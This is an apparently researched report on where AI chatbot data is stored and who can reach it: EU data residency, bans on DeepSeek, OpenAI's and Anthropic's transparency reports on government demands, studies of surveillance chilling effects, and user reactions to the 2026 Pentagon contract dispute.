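France's national health data platform, set up in 2019, shows how slow a move to a domestic host can be. The health ministry chose Microsoft's cloud as a temporary host for two years. A French alternative seemed to meet the security requirements, but it cost more and would have taken five to eight months longer. Six years later, the data was still with Microsoft. By April 2026 the platform had chosen a French host, Scaleway, according to testimony in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 32* (2026).

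The French state is shifting its new purchases to sovereign services faster than it is replacing the software it already has. Richard reports that 70% of its new public cloud contracts go to sovereign services. Yet the education ministry signed a large contract for Microsoft products shortly before the Senate inquiry reported in July 2025, even though school authorities had been told to stop introducing Microsoft and Google office software. Cyrielle Chatelain, who wrote the National Assembly inquiry's report of July 2026, puts French public bodies' purchases of American software at €1.5 billion or more. That figure covers all kinds of software, so it cannot be compared directly with the cloud contracts, but it gives an idea of how much would have to be replaced.

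### Does safety review stay in the region?

AI providers now offer regional storage too. In February 2025, OpenAI began letting business customers keep ChatGPT data in Europe. API customers who chose the European region could have their requests processed there without OpenAI storing them. Not storing requests avoided the question of where to keep monitoring logs, but made slow or scattered misuse harder to detect.

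For an AI service, "data residency" can refer to where the provider stores the conversation, where the model runs, or where people review flagged exchanges. A promise about one does not necessarily cover the others. In 2025 Microsoft let customers of its Azure cloud choose a "global" deployment of OpenAI's models, which stored data in the customer's region but could process prompts anywhere. A "data zone" deployment kept processing within the EU.

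Microsoft also promised that if a customer deployed the models in the European Economic Area, the employees who read flagged prompts would be there as well. This reduces the number of countries in which staff can see the data, but it doesn't change who controls it. If a hospital in Munich uses such a service and a classifier flags a doctor's question about a lethal dose, the prompt stays in Europe and a reviewer in Europe reads it. Microsoft, as an American company, could still receive a US order to hand over the text.

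A provider's promise to keep data in one region may not cover models it adds from another company. When Microsoft expanded the use of Anthropic's models in its Copilot office assistant in January 2026, it excluded them from its EU Data Boundary, the commitment to store and process European customers' data in Europe, and switched them off by default for customers in the EU. An administrator who turned them on could therefore be sending documents outside Europe.

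Choosing a European developer does not necessarily solve the problem either. Azure also offers models from Mistral AI, so a French ministry could use a French model and still leave its prompts with an American cloud company. A developer's ownership can also change. One solution Chatelain lists is a "golden share" in Mistral, which would give the French state special rights in the company.

For the most sensitive work, Google and Microsoft offer AI systems that run entirely disconnected from the companies' own networks. Google told the National Assembly that these systems are popular in defence and finance. Disconnection protects the customer much more strongly than regional storage does, but the provider can no longer monitor for misuse, so only the customer can.

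### Government bans on DeepSeek

Governments acted much faster against DeepSeek, whose chatbot became popular around the world in January 2025. DeepSeek stated in its privacy policy that it stored users' data in China. Some governments banned the chatbot only from official devices, while privacy regulators tried to restrict the public service.

| Place | Date | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | January 2025 | The privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data |
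| Taiwan | January–February 2025 | The government barred public agencies from using it |
| Australia | February 2025 | The government ordered its removal from official devices |
| South Korea | February–April 2025 | New downloads stopped while DeepSeek changed its privacy practices |
| Germany | June 2025 | Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as unlawful |
| Czech Republic | July 2025 | The government banned it from public administration |

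The governments acted against DeepSeek for different reasons. DeepSeek had told the Italian regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it, which made an order almost inevitable. South Korea's regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a company affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, without the users' consent. Australia and the Czech Republic acted on security grounds. None of these governments had published evidence that Chinese intelligence had read a particular user's chats. They acted on what Chinese law permits, much as Schrems had done with US law.

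The Berlin case follows the Schrems judgments most closely. The commissioner concluded that DeepSeek had not shown that users' data was protected in China to a level equivalent to the EU's. Transfers to the United States have to meet the same test, but American companies can rely on the Data Privacy Framework, and the EU has no such agreement with China. If the Court of Justice annuls the framework, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to rely more on contractual clauses and their own assessments of US surveillance law. European regulators would then find it harder to justify treating American and Chinese chatbots differently, though they could still point to independent courts and public oversight in the United States.

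These bans mostly concern DeepSeek's own service. A public body that downloads the company's open-weight model and runs it on its own servers sends no prompts to China. The Czech cybersecurity agency exempted such use if the servers had no contact with DeepSeek's. The model may still contain political bias or security flaws.

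## What do transparency reports show, and do they restore trust?

European courts and regulators judged American and Chinese services largely by what each country's law permits. Companies' periodic transparency reports instead count government demands for user data and the companies' responses. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports suggest that police demands for chatbot data are still rare but growing quickly. They contain much less about intelligence agencies, because US law restricts what companies may publish.

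### How the reports began

In 2010, Google published the first transparency report by a technology company, the "Government Requests tool", which covered demands for user data and content removal. *Exploring best practices for transparency reporting and user notice* (Ross, 2026) recounts this history for the Global Network Initiative (GNI), whose members include technology companies and civil society groups. Six companies published such reports in 2012, more than 60 did in 2015, and 88 had done so by 2021, according to *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024).

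Many companies started publishing transparency reports after the PRISM story broke in June 2013. A low count of secret government demands would have supported their denials about PRISM, but gag orders kept them from publishing how many they received.

On 11 June 2013 Google asked the government for permission to publish totals, and a week later it petitioned the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook and LinkedIn filed similar motions, and Apple filed a supporting brief, according to EFF's timeline of the dispute.

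The five companies settled in January 2014. Deputy Attorney General James Cole offered them two formats, both using reporting bands, which are wide ranges such as 0–249. A company could publish separate totals for different kinds of demand in bands of 1,000, or one combined total in bands of 250. Cole (2014) called this "an appropriate balance" between national security and transparency.

A company that received its first order under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), or a new kind of order, had to wait two years before including it in its transparency report. *Department of Justice announces new gag-order deal* explains that this delay gave agencies time to use a new source before the public learned about it.

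The first figures appeared within days. Microsoft, Google and Facebook each reported between 0 and 999 FISA requests for content in the first half of 2013. Oreskovic (2014) reported that the various requests affected a fraction of a percent of each company's users. That was good evidence that the NSA was not collecting everybody's messages through these companies, but it was little comfort to a foreign journalist or official who might be one of the few targets.

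Twitter had not joined the settlement and wanted to publish more. According to its complaint, Twitter submitted a draft report in April 2014, and the government replied five months later that the draft contained classified information. Twitter sued, but a federal appeals court ruled against it in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024.

### Choosing a reporting band

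Congress wrote the bands into law in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 and added two more formats. PolicyRisk's *Public Reporting by Persons Subject to Orders* summarizes all four.

| Band | How often | Detail | Delay | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Every six months | Separate totals for National Security Letters and FISA demands | Six months for FISA figures | Google, Microsoft and Facebook in 2014 |
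| 500 | Every six months | Separate totals | Six months for FISA figures | Apple |
| 250 | Every six months | One combined total | None | OpenAI |
| 100 | Once a year | One combined total | One year | Anthropic |

A company that wants to report a narrower range has to give up detail, and it must also wait a year to use the narrowest one. Suppose a company receives 40 National Security Letters and three FISA orders for content in six months, and nothing for the rest of the year. It would publish 0–499 letters and 0–499 orders for content if it reported in bands of 500. It would publish a single combined range of 0–249 if it used bands of 250, or 0–99 after a year's delay if it used bands of 100.

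None of these would reveal that the company had received an order for content. The combined formats also count the two kinds of demand together, although only a FISA order can obtain conversations.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have counted

Companies face no such limits when they count ordinary requests from police and prosecutors. The figures below come from reports by OpenAI and Anthropic. The numbers in brackets show how many requests led the company to disclose data. A dash means that OpenAI's figures are missing, not that it received no requests.

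| Company and period | Content requests | Non-content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January–June 2024 | 8 (6) | 29 (18) | 0 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 (10) | 57 (43) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2025 | — | — | — |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 (62) | 224 (146) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 (—) | 620 (—) | 28 (—) |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
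| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 (2) | 20 (7) | 0 |

In the second half of 2025, Anthropic also received seven requests to preserve data, covering 29 accounts. By late November 2026, Anthropic's transparency page had ban totals up to June 2026, but its latest report on government requests only covered the period up to December 2025.

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts in response to 62 requests, or about 1.4 accounts per request. OpenAI does not seem to have complied with a broad reverse-prompt warrant in that period, because identifying everyone who typed a common phrase would probably have involved many more accounts.

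The disclosure rates are harder to interpret because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives its reasons for not disclosing data. OpenAI provided data for 70% of content and non-content requests in the second half of 2025, and Anthropic for 41%. Anthropic may have resisted more often, received more faulty requests, or had no matching data. Its percentage is also based on only 22 requests.

### Are demands growing faster than use?

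OpenAI received 37 requests in the first half of 2024 and 794 in the first half of 2026, about 21 times as many. Part of the increase reflects ChatGPT's growth. In August 2025, the head of ChatGPT announced that its weekly users had quadrupled in a year, according to *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*.

Between the second half of 2024 and the second half of 2025, total requests rose from 71 to 309, a factor of 4.4, but requests per user hardly changed. Content requests rose faster, by a factor of 5.8, but started at only 13.

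Police requests rose by another factor of 2.6 in the first half of 2026, to 794, and this time they probably grew faster than use. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and would have needed roughly 2 billion in the first half of 2026 to keep the number of requests per user the same.

Pfefferkorn had predicted such an increase in October 2025, when the first known federal warrant for ChatGPT data became public. She expected other agencies to send requests once they learned that OpenAI could supply useful data. The timing fits her prediction, but other explanations are possible because OpenAI does not publish what kinds of crime the requests concern.

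The risk to an average user is still tiny. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data from at most 392 accounts in response to these requests, or about one for every 2 million weekly users. The risk is much higher for someone under criminal investigation, and it may also be much higher for an activist in a country that prosecutes dissent.

### What a breakdown by country reveals

Apple received 32,240 government requests about accounts in the second half of 2025, more than 100 times as many as OpenAI. Apple stores photos, e-mails and phone backups, which investigators have sought for years. The comparison suggests that demands on AI companies could rise much further as chatbots accumulate similar records.

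Apple also breaks its figures down by country. The table covers requests about accounts, and the last column is calculated from Apple's numbers.

| Country | Requests | Requests where Apple provided content | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16,809 | 7,845 | 47% |
| Brazil | 3,952 | 1,942 | 49% |
| United Kingdom | 3,296 | 2 | 0.1% |
| Germany | 3,121 | 2 | 0.1% |
| Mainland China | 441 | 293 | 66% |

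Apple gave content to the Chinese authorities in two-thirds of their requests, which fits the earlier concern about moving iCloud data to China. But Brazil, which has no general localization law, also obtained content in about half of its requests, so local storage is not the only way authorities can get content. The British figure is misleadingly low because British agencies can use a separate agreement under the CLOUD Act, through which Apple received between 2,000 and 2,499 warrants for content.

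OpenAI and Anthropic publish only worldwide totals for government requests, so a user in India cannot tell whether Indian police have obtained anyone's chats or whether OpenAI rejected all their requests. Because OpenAI handles requests through both US and Irish companies, it could presumably at least report the totals for each separately.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to report on orders from European authorities, and OpenAI published a report under that law covering 2025. Most countries have no equivalent. According to Ross, laws that mandate transparency reports less often require companies to cover government demands.

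### What "0–249" means

OpenAI reported 0–249 national security demands affecting 0–249 accounts for the second half of 2025. Anthropic reported 0–99 demands targeting 0–99 accounts for all of 2024. These ranges all include zero, so readers cannot tell whether an intelligence agency has ever obtained a conversation from either company.

The upper limits are more informative. The combined total must include directives under Section 702, so if the reports are accurate, the US government did not use these legal tools to target thousands of ChatGPT accounts in late 2025. The limits do not cover data an agency intercepts without the company's help, or demands sent to another company, such as a cloud provider hosting the model.

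The number of accounts matters more than the number of orders. In the same six months, Apple received between 500 and 999 FISA orders for content, covering between 77,500 and 77,999 accounts, or at least 77 accounts per order. Ordinary account requests from governments worldwide named 95,241 accounts.

Apple's numbers used to be much smaller. For the first half of 2013, it reported 0–249 demands of all kinds, affecting 0–249 accounts, according to *Microsoft, Google, Yahoo and others release government data request*. OpenAI now reports the same range, which offers little reassurance that its numbers will stay low over the next ten years.

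Some companies do report zero national security requests. Automattic, which runs WordPress.com, lists "None" for every half-year from 2020 to mid-2025 on its transparency page. It can do this because the bands apply to a company "subject to a nondisclosure requirement", according to GovInfo's *Public reporting by persons subject to orders*, and a company that has received no secret demand is under no such requirement.

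OpenAI's and Anthropic's use of the bands does not prove that either company has received a national security demand. OpenAI's report for the second half of 2024 had no section on national security, and its report for the second half of 2025 did. The company may have received its first demand in between, or it may have adopted the range as a precaution, because a company that publishes "none" for years and then switches to "0–249" reveals that it has received its first demand.

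A company can state that it has never received an order for bulk data, as Apple does. Such a statement would address one of the public's main fears about intelligence agencies, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports for the second half of 2025 don't include one.

### Disclosures that the counts leave out

OpenAI's table of government requests leaves out most of the reports the company makes about its users. According to OpenAI, its child-safety reports may identify the user responsible, and the national clearing house forwards them to the police. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 794 government requests and made about 160 times as many child-safety reports. Several reports can concern the same user, so the number of users reported is smaller. OpenAI publishes the total number of these reports separately, so a reader who looks only at the government requests would underestimate how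 often user data reaches the police.

The government-request reports also exclude referrals. OpenAI announced its total for one quarter separately, and Anthropic has published no total. The reports don't cover the millions of conversations demanded in the New York Times lawsuit either, because the request came from a private party. Apple, by contrast, reports requests from private parties in the United States as a separate category.

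Police can also get chats without asking the provider. The Washington Post reviewed court cases involving chatbot transcripts and found that the transcripts often came from searches of users' devices, according to the Daily Herald. A man in Missouri let an officer search his phone without a warrant, and no provider's report would include that search.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports how often it has disclosed the wrong person's data or been fooled by a criminal posing as a police officer. Their government-request reports also omit the number of flagged conversations that staff read. That number may matter more than the number of warrants to someone worried about privacy, since an employee can read a conversation that no government requests.

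Rights groups have asked for more detailed transparency reports. In December 2025, EFF called on AI companies to count bulk orders separately, which would expose broad reverse-prompt warrants. Groups at GNI's meeting wanted companies to name the agency behind each demand and explain how they responded. Ross adds that current reports do not appear to cover government demands to change an AI model's training data or safeguards.

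OpenAI and Anthropic publish more than most of their competitors. Ross names no other leading AI developers as having begun to report on government demands in recent years. DeepSeek, Mistral AI and xAI do not appear to have published comparable counts for their chatbots. Google, Microsoft and Meta have reported on government requests for years, but company-wide totals do not show how many requests concerned Gemini, Copilot or Meta AI.

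*Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) mentions that GNI is preparing a report on how governments and others obtain generative AI data through legal processes.

### Do the reports make users more trusting?

Nobody appears to have tested whether reading a report on government requests changes people's trust in a company. The closest experiments concern tools that show people what a company has recorded about them.

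Farke, Balash and colleagues (2021), in *Are Privacy Dashboards Good for End Users?*, surveyed 153 people about Google's My Activity page, where users can review and delete records of their searches and other activity. The amount of detail surprised many of them, but after viewing the page, participants were significantly less concerned about data collection and significantly more likely to see benefits in it. The researchers concluded that such tools can improve people's opinion of a service "without necessarily changing users' behaviors".

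Openness can make a company seem more honest while making people like its practices less. In *'Surprised, Shocked, Worried'* (2022), participants used a tool that lists data Facebook receives from other websites and apps. Afterwards they rated Facebook as slightly more honest, but they found its use of their data much less predictable and felt less comfortable with the collection.

The two tools revealed different things, which may explain the results. Google users probably expected Google to have their searches, but many Facebook users didn't know that other companies were sending Facebook their data. About 85% of participants had never heard of the tool. If the same pattern holds for chatbots, a low count of police requests might reassure people, but a count of conversations read by staff might alarm them.

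Transparency reports differ from both tools because they contain totals about strangers, whereas a dashboard contains the user's own data. The studies also asked participants to look at the tools, but few ChatGPT users are likely to seek out a two-page PDF about subpoenas. Journalists and advocacy groups are the main readers of these reports, so any effect on the public probably comes through them.

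Notifying the affected user is more directly useful, because the user can then hire a lawyer and challenge the demand. Anthropic and OpenAI both promise such notices, with similar exceptions. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, commits to at least ten days' notice when it can reach the user and the law allows it.

Transparency reports may reassure people without informing them. OpenAI's reported range of "0–249" looks small and official, and few readers will know that Apple once published the same range. Low numbers also do not resolve objections to the law itself, such as the one that ended Privacy Shield.

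### Do they restrain governments and companies?

The reports could be valuable even if they never affect users' trust. Supporters argue that officials are less likely to abuse a secret power if the public can see how often they use it. This works only if the figures are good enough to check and somebody checks them.

Bellon, Haller and colleagues (2024) tested both conditions in *An Empirical Analysis on the Use and Reporting of National Security Letters*, using government statistics, reports from 55 US companies and the few letters that companies had been able to publish. Of the 41 companies with relevant data, 13 stated that they had never received a letter, and most of the others reported the lowest band.

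The researchers found that two government publications gave different totals for the number of requests for information in these letters in 2021. One reported 31,825 and the other 39,214, which is 23% higher. The higher figure was wrong. Apparently nobody had publicly pointed out this error, or a smaller one for 2019, before the researchers told the government, which agreed to correct both.

This is discouraging evidence about public scrutiny. If an error of more than 7,000 requests can go unnoticed for years, a real increase of that size might too. But the researchers could find the error only because the government had to publish the figures.

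The companies' reports were less useful for checking the government. Bellon and colleagues had to exclude 17 companies that reported National Security Letters and FISA demands as a single total. OpenAI and Anthropic also combine the two, so future researchers will have the same problem with AI companies.

The USA FREEDOM Act made more individual cases public by making gag orders easier to challenge. All but two of the letters in the collection became public after it passed, but companies published only 0.3% of the letters the government issued between 2015 and 2020.

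Advocacy groups use the companies' reports. Paradigm Initiative uses them in its annual assessment of digital rights across Africa, and Bolo Bhi uses them in lawsuits over online censorship in Pakistan. Yet some companies told GNI that they rarely hear from such groups after publishing a report. Ross warns that companies may find it harder to justify voluntary reports internally if they think nobody reads them, especially when new laws require other kinds of reporting.

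The best evidence that transparency reports have a practical effect comes from inside the companies. A company has to record every demand to publish a count, and it may then notice a trend. One company at the GNI meeting had made significant changes to how it collects and keeps user data, partly because government demands were becoming broader. Ross does not name the company or give figures, so it is unclear how much data the changes protected.

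## Do users who distrust an AI provider leave, or say less?

Someone who stops trusting an AI provider can switch to another provider, use a local model or stop using AI altogether. If enough people do this, downloads and market shares will change. But people can also stay and say less. A woman who still asks ChatGPT for recipes but no longer asks it about abortion remains a customer, so OpenAI's market share doesn't change.

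Self-censorship would be hard to detect from outside the company, even if it were common. Suppose that 2% of prompts concern subjects that people fear could get them into trouble, where privacy matters most to them, and that users stop sending a quarter of these prompts. Total use would fall by only 0.5%, which a fast-growing service would make up within days.

Researchers call it a "chilling effect" when people give up lawful speech or searches because they think they are being watched. The best-known attempts to measure this online examined the use of an encyclopedia and a search engine in the months around the Snowden disclosures of June 2013.

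### Wikipedia articles about terrorism

In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) tested whether people avoided terrorism-related Wikipedia articles after learning about NSA surveillance. He chose 48 English articles that matched terrorism keywords the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor the media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". He collected their monthly view counts from January 2012 to August 2014, a total of 81 million views.

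The articles averaged about 2.8 million views a month before June 2013 and 2.2 million afterwards, a fall of 19%. To separate a sudden drop from a gradual decline, Penney fitted a trend line with a break in June 2013:

views = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × month + *β*₂ × (1 after the break, 0 before) + *β*₃ × months since the break

Here *β*₁ is the monthly trend before the disclosures, *β*₂ is the sudden change in June 2013, and *β*₃ is the change in the trend afterwards. He did the same for several comparison groups that he expected surveillance not to affect.

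| Articles | Sudden fall in June 2013 | Trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 48 on terrorism | Over 30% | No significant change |
| The same without the article on Hamas | Just under 25% | From gaining 41,000 views a month to losing 26,000 |
| 30 that raised the most privacy concern | 26% | From gaining 26,000 views a month to losing 12,000 |
| 23 on domestic security | 19% | No significant change |
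| 34 on infrastructure | 2%, not significant | No significant change |
| 26 of the most popular | 7%, not significant | No significant change |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | No significant change |

Fear of the NSA can hardly explain why reading fell 15% across all of English Wikipedia. If reading of the terrorism articles would have fallen by the same 15% anyway, the chilling effect is about 10 percentage points, not 25.

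Views of the domestic security articles, the closest in subject to the terrorism articles, fell by 19%. Penney describes this fall as statistically insignificant, but his table gives a *p*-value of 0.010, which would normally count as significant. When he corrected for the tendency of one month's views to resemble the previous month's, the fall for the security articles shrank to 7% and was not significant, while views of the terrorism articles still fell by 25%. The gap between the two groups was therefore 7 points before the correction and 18 points after it.

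The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. It depends on excluding the article on Hamas, which had 1.2 million views in July 2014, during a war in Gaza, compared with about 72,000 in a typical month. Excluding it is reasonable because wars make people look things up, but other events may have affected other articles, and Penney did not adjust for those. His data also end 14 months after the disclosures.

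Penney also asked 415 people recruited online whether they would avoid each subject if they knew the government was monitoring online activity. On a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), the average answer was 2.62. Most people evidently did not expect to change what they read, so a survey alone might have missed the effect Penney found in the view counts.

### The dispute in court

The Wikimedia Foundation used Penney's work in a lawsuit against the NSA. The Justice Department hired a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to examine it. In *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), he called Penney's method "deeply flawed, inappropriate, and likely biased".

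His most serious objection is that Penney's model assumes a single break in June 2013. If views had started to fall a few months earlier for some other reason, the change would still appear in the model as an effect of the disclosures. Views of the 47 articles without Hamas peaked in April 2013, not May. The Boston Marathon bombing that April may have sent people to articles about terrorism, and some of the later fall could be readers losing interest.

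Adding up views across articles also gives the most popular articles the most influence on the total. The four most viewed were about Pakistan, Iran, Nigeria and Afghanistan, which people read about for school, work and travel. Views of the Iran article had been declining erratically since January 2012. Salzberg extended the data to November 2018, with a gap from September 2014 to June 2015, and found no long-term decline from the level before June 2013. This is a strong argument against a permanent effect, but a temporary one could have faded by then.

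Some of his other points are less convincing. He found that readership of 35 of the 48 articles peaked before May 2013, but an article can peak during a news event in 2012 and still lose readers suddenly in June 2013. He also objected that only half of the monthly totals lay within the model's 95% confidence interval, but such an interval usually shows the uncertainty about the trend line, and many more than 5% of individual months can fall outside it.

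Penney rejected the criticism in his *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2019), and each man was an expert for one side of a lawsuit. The view counts support a drop in mid-2013 that was larger for terrorism articles than for Wikipedia as a whole, but it is much less clear how much of that drop the NSA caused.

### Google searches in eleven countries

A second study, *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2015), tracked 282 search terms through 2013 in the United States and its ten largest trading partners, including Germany, Brazil, Japan and China. The terms came from the same Homeland Security list, Google's 50 top searches of the year, and a group of young people in Massachusetts whom the researchers asked for embarrassing topics. Almost 6,000 online workers then rated how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the US government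 or with a friend.

The comparison group was the terms that raters thought less likely to cause trouble:

effect = change in risky searches − change in other searches

The researchers also allowed for each term's usual popularity, differences between countries and week-to-week changes. They measured searches on Google's index, which runs from 0 to 100 and averaged about 13 for these terms.

| Searches that might cause trouble with | United States | Ten other countries |
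|---|---|---|
| The US government | Fell by 3.3 points | Fell by 1.9 points |
| A friend | No significant change | Fell by 0.5 points |

Marthews and Tucker report that searches that might cause trouble with the government fell by roughly 10% overall. Wittes (2014), in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, reports that Tucker had earlier put the American fall at about 5%. The fall still appeared when Marthews and Tucker looked only at the five weeks before and after the disclosures, although it was somewhat smaller outside the United States. It did not appear when they repeated the test on the same dates in 2012, so an ordinary summer lull is an unlikely explanation. Their data stop at the end of 2013.

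The statistician Thomas Lumley (2014) thought the headlines about an early version of the study were wildly exaggerated. In *Who's afraid of the NSA?*, he accepted that American searches had changed by a small but definite amount. But he pointed out that embarrassing searches had fallen in a similar way, so either something else was responsible or people were "worried about the NSA seeing their searches for porn". His objection applies less to the 2015 version, in which only searches that might cause trouble with the government fell significantly in the United States.

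Another weakness of the comparison group is that it includes many of Google's top searches of 2013, some of which became popular because of events in the second half of the year. These would make the comparison group rise after June even if nobody was afraid. The 2012 test would not reveal this problem, because the list reflects what was popular in 2013. But this problem probably doesn't explain the whole result, since risky searches also fell when measured on their own.

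The averages for the ten countries are weak evidence about Chinese and South Korean users. Google was not among the two largest search engines in China, and people there often reached it through software that made them appear to be in another country. Its market share in South Korea was also small.

These studies suggest that users more often said less than left. DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promotes its privacy, gained users after the disclosures, but at the end of 2013 its traffic was still only 0.4% of Google's. Tucker acknowledged that the data could not show whether people abroad had switched to other search engines. If the most worried users had left Google, risky searches would have become a smaller share of the total, and Google's index would have looked the same as if those users had stayed but avoided such searches.

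### What chatbot users say and what they type

Researchers have no equally good measurement for chatbots. Wikipedia publishes how often people read each article, but AI companies do not publish how many prompts concern abortion, drugs or immigration. Researchers therefore still rely on the older studies. The 2026 paper *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* cites both the Wikipedia and the Google research.

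S&P Global's *Are we the data?* (2026) reports that 54% of US consumers had used generative AI, and a third of those users did so every day. When asked about the technology's future, 51% of consumers chose risks to their data privacy as a concern, more than chose fraud or job losses. But "data privacy" could refer to hackers, advertising or model training as well as the police. The survey also relied on what people said and did not measure whether they had stopped typing certain things into AI tools.

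*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) examined women's use of chatbots for sexual and reproductive health, a subject on which some US states have criminal laws. The women often saw chatbots as a greater privacy risk than search engines, period-tracking apps or healthcare providers. Yet they gave chatbots more personal details, partly because the conversation felt intimate and they wanted advice that fitted their situation.

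Users in the study worried about surveillance and criminal charges, but tended to dismiss more abstract harms, such as a company selling anonymized data to unknown buyers. If other users think the same way, one report of an arrest may affect them more than a long privacy policy. The study found no evidence that popular chatbots "engage in proactive surveillance", but that finding doesn't cover misuse monitoring and referrals.

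Christakis goes further, stating that uncertainty about confidentiality makes people censor themselves, avoid the most valuable uses of chatbots or disclose too much. He does not measure how often people do any of these things. The research he cites finds that people confide in chatbots at least as readily as in other people, and that even users who express privacy concerns do not consistently protect themselves.

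Researchers call this gap between what people say and do the privacy paradox. Penney thought his results contradicted it, because Wikipedia readers seemed to act on their fears. The two findings may be compatible if people weigh what they would lose by not asking. Most people lose almost nothing by skipping an encyclopedia article about dirty bombs, but someone with a frightening symptom in the middle of the night loses much more by not asking about it. If so, people with other sources of help would be the first to stop asking an AI such questions, and those with nobody else to ask would continue.

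The evidence about chatbots is also mostly American. The British study mentioned earlier tested whether people understood the privacy risks, but not whether they told chatbots less as a result. None of these studies can show whether users in Brazil, India or Germany have become more cautious.

An AI provider could test whether users say less when they know that staff may read flagged chats. It could show a clear notice to a randomly chosen group and compare how often they and other users ask about sensitive subjects. It would need to publish only the totals, not any conversations. The result might be awkward for the provider, because a strong effect would suggest that users had not previously understood who could read their chats.

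### The weekend after the Pentagon agreement

The best record of users leaving an AI provider comes from early 2026. On Friday, 27 February, Anthropic lost its contract with the Pentagon after refusing to let its AI be used for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). The deal was worth up to $200 million, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026).

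The next day, nearly four times as many Americans removed the ChatGPT app as on that Friday. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), published for the research firm Sensor Tower, gives these figures and daily estimates of downloads and active users. All changes in the table are relative to the previous day.

| Measure | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| US downloads, Friday 27 February | +14% | +37% |
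| US downloads, Saturday 28 February | −13% | +51% |
| US daily users, Saturday 28 February | −13% | +5% |
| US daily users, Sunday 1 March | −5% | +8% |
| Daily users worldwide, Monday 2 March | +3% | +10% |

Between 28 February and 3 March, Americans removed ChatGPT at about three times the average rate of the previous 30 days. Over those four days, the extra removals equalled about eight days' worth at the usual rate. That is a real protest, but the figures do not include the number of people involved.

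ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by about 17% from Friday to Sunday. Some of that was probably the normal weekend dip, since many people use chatbots for work or school. Sensor Tower also put ChatGPT's US daily users just 2% below the previous week. Visits to its website were down 17% from the previous week, but both comparisons were with Monday 23 February, so a weekend dip could account for some of the fall in visits.

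Claude gained a lot from a small part of ChatGPT's audience. Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT had 60 times as many mobile users, so if 1% of them had started using Claude, its mobile audience would have grown by 60%. Claude's app rose from 124th place in Apple's US store in late January to first on 28 February, and on 2 March it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time, by Sensor Tower's count. Revenue from subscriptions bought in the app rose by 28% on the Friday and 25% on the Saturday, so some newcomers were willing to pay.

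Not all of these people had left OpenAI. Anyone can install Claude and keep ChatGPT, and Google's Gemini also gained US downloads although it had no part in the dispute. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* reports that an online boycott campaign claimed more than 1.5 million participants, including people who had only shared a message or registered on the campaign's website. Even if all of them had cancelled a subscription, they would have been about 0.2% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users.

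It is unclear how long the reaction lasted. Sensor Tower's figures end on 3 March, when removals were still rising and Claude remained in first place. ChatGPT's worldwide daily users had already increased again on the Monday, though that could be because people were returning to work. There appears to be no public count of how many of those who removed the app later reinstalled it.

### Surveillance, weapons or politics?

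The boycott is also hard to interpret because people can remove an app without saying why. Anthropic had refused both mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, so its new users may have admired it for either. According to Axios, the Pentagon had agreed to similar limits in OpenAI's contract. People who left OpenAI may have doubted that it would enforce those limits, or objected to any military work. The boycott's organizers accused OpenAI of putting profit ahead of safety, which could cover all of these complaints.

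Politics probably mattered too. President Trump had called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company" shortly before it lost the contract, so installing Claude was also a way to oppose him. Similarweb, another research firm, estimated that Claude's US downloads that week were about 20 times their January level, but cautioned that the defence dispute might not be the only reason. OpenAI had also begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT that month, which gave some users another reason to try a competitor.

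Even people who objected to surveillance may not have been worried about their own chats. The dispute was about what the Pentagon could do with an AI model, such as analysing data it already had. It did not give the Pentagon access to ChatGPT conversations. A user who feared such access would have gained little by moving to Claude, because Anthropic also monitors for misuse and must obey the same US warrants and intelligence directives. Deleting the app leaves stored conversations on OpenAI's servers until the user deletes them too.

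The episode is good evidence that a noticeable minority of users will quickly leave a provider over its conduct. It is poor evidence about how users react to misuse monitoring, because it reflected whether people wanted to support OpenAI as a company.

### After Tumbler Ridge and the Florida arrest

Reports about police referrals would be a better test, because they concern what happens to users' own words. No published figures appear to show a change in downloads, active users or sensitive prompts after either the Tumbler Ridge shooting or the Florida arrest.

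The effect of Tumbler Ridge on users would be difficult to study. The news that OpenAI had not reported the shooter came out in February 2026, the same month as the Pentagon agreement, so monthly figures would combine the reactions to both. Users may also have reacted in opposite ways. Some may have been alarmed that staff read private conversations, while others may have been angry that OpenAI had not passed on the staff's warning. A parent might have trusted OpenAI more after it promised to report such threats in future.

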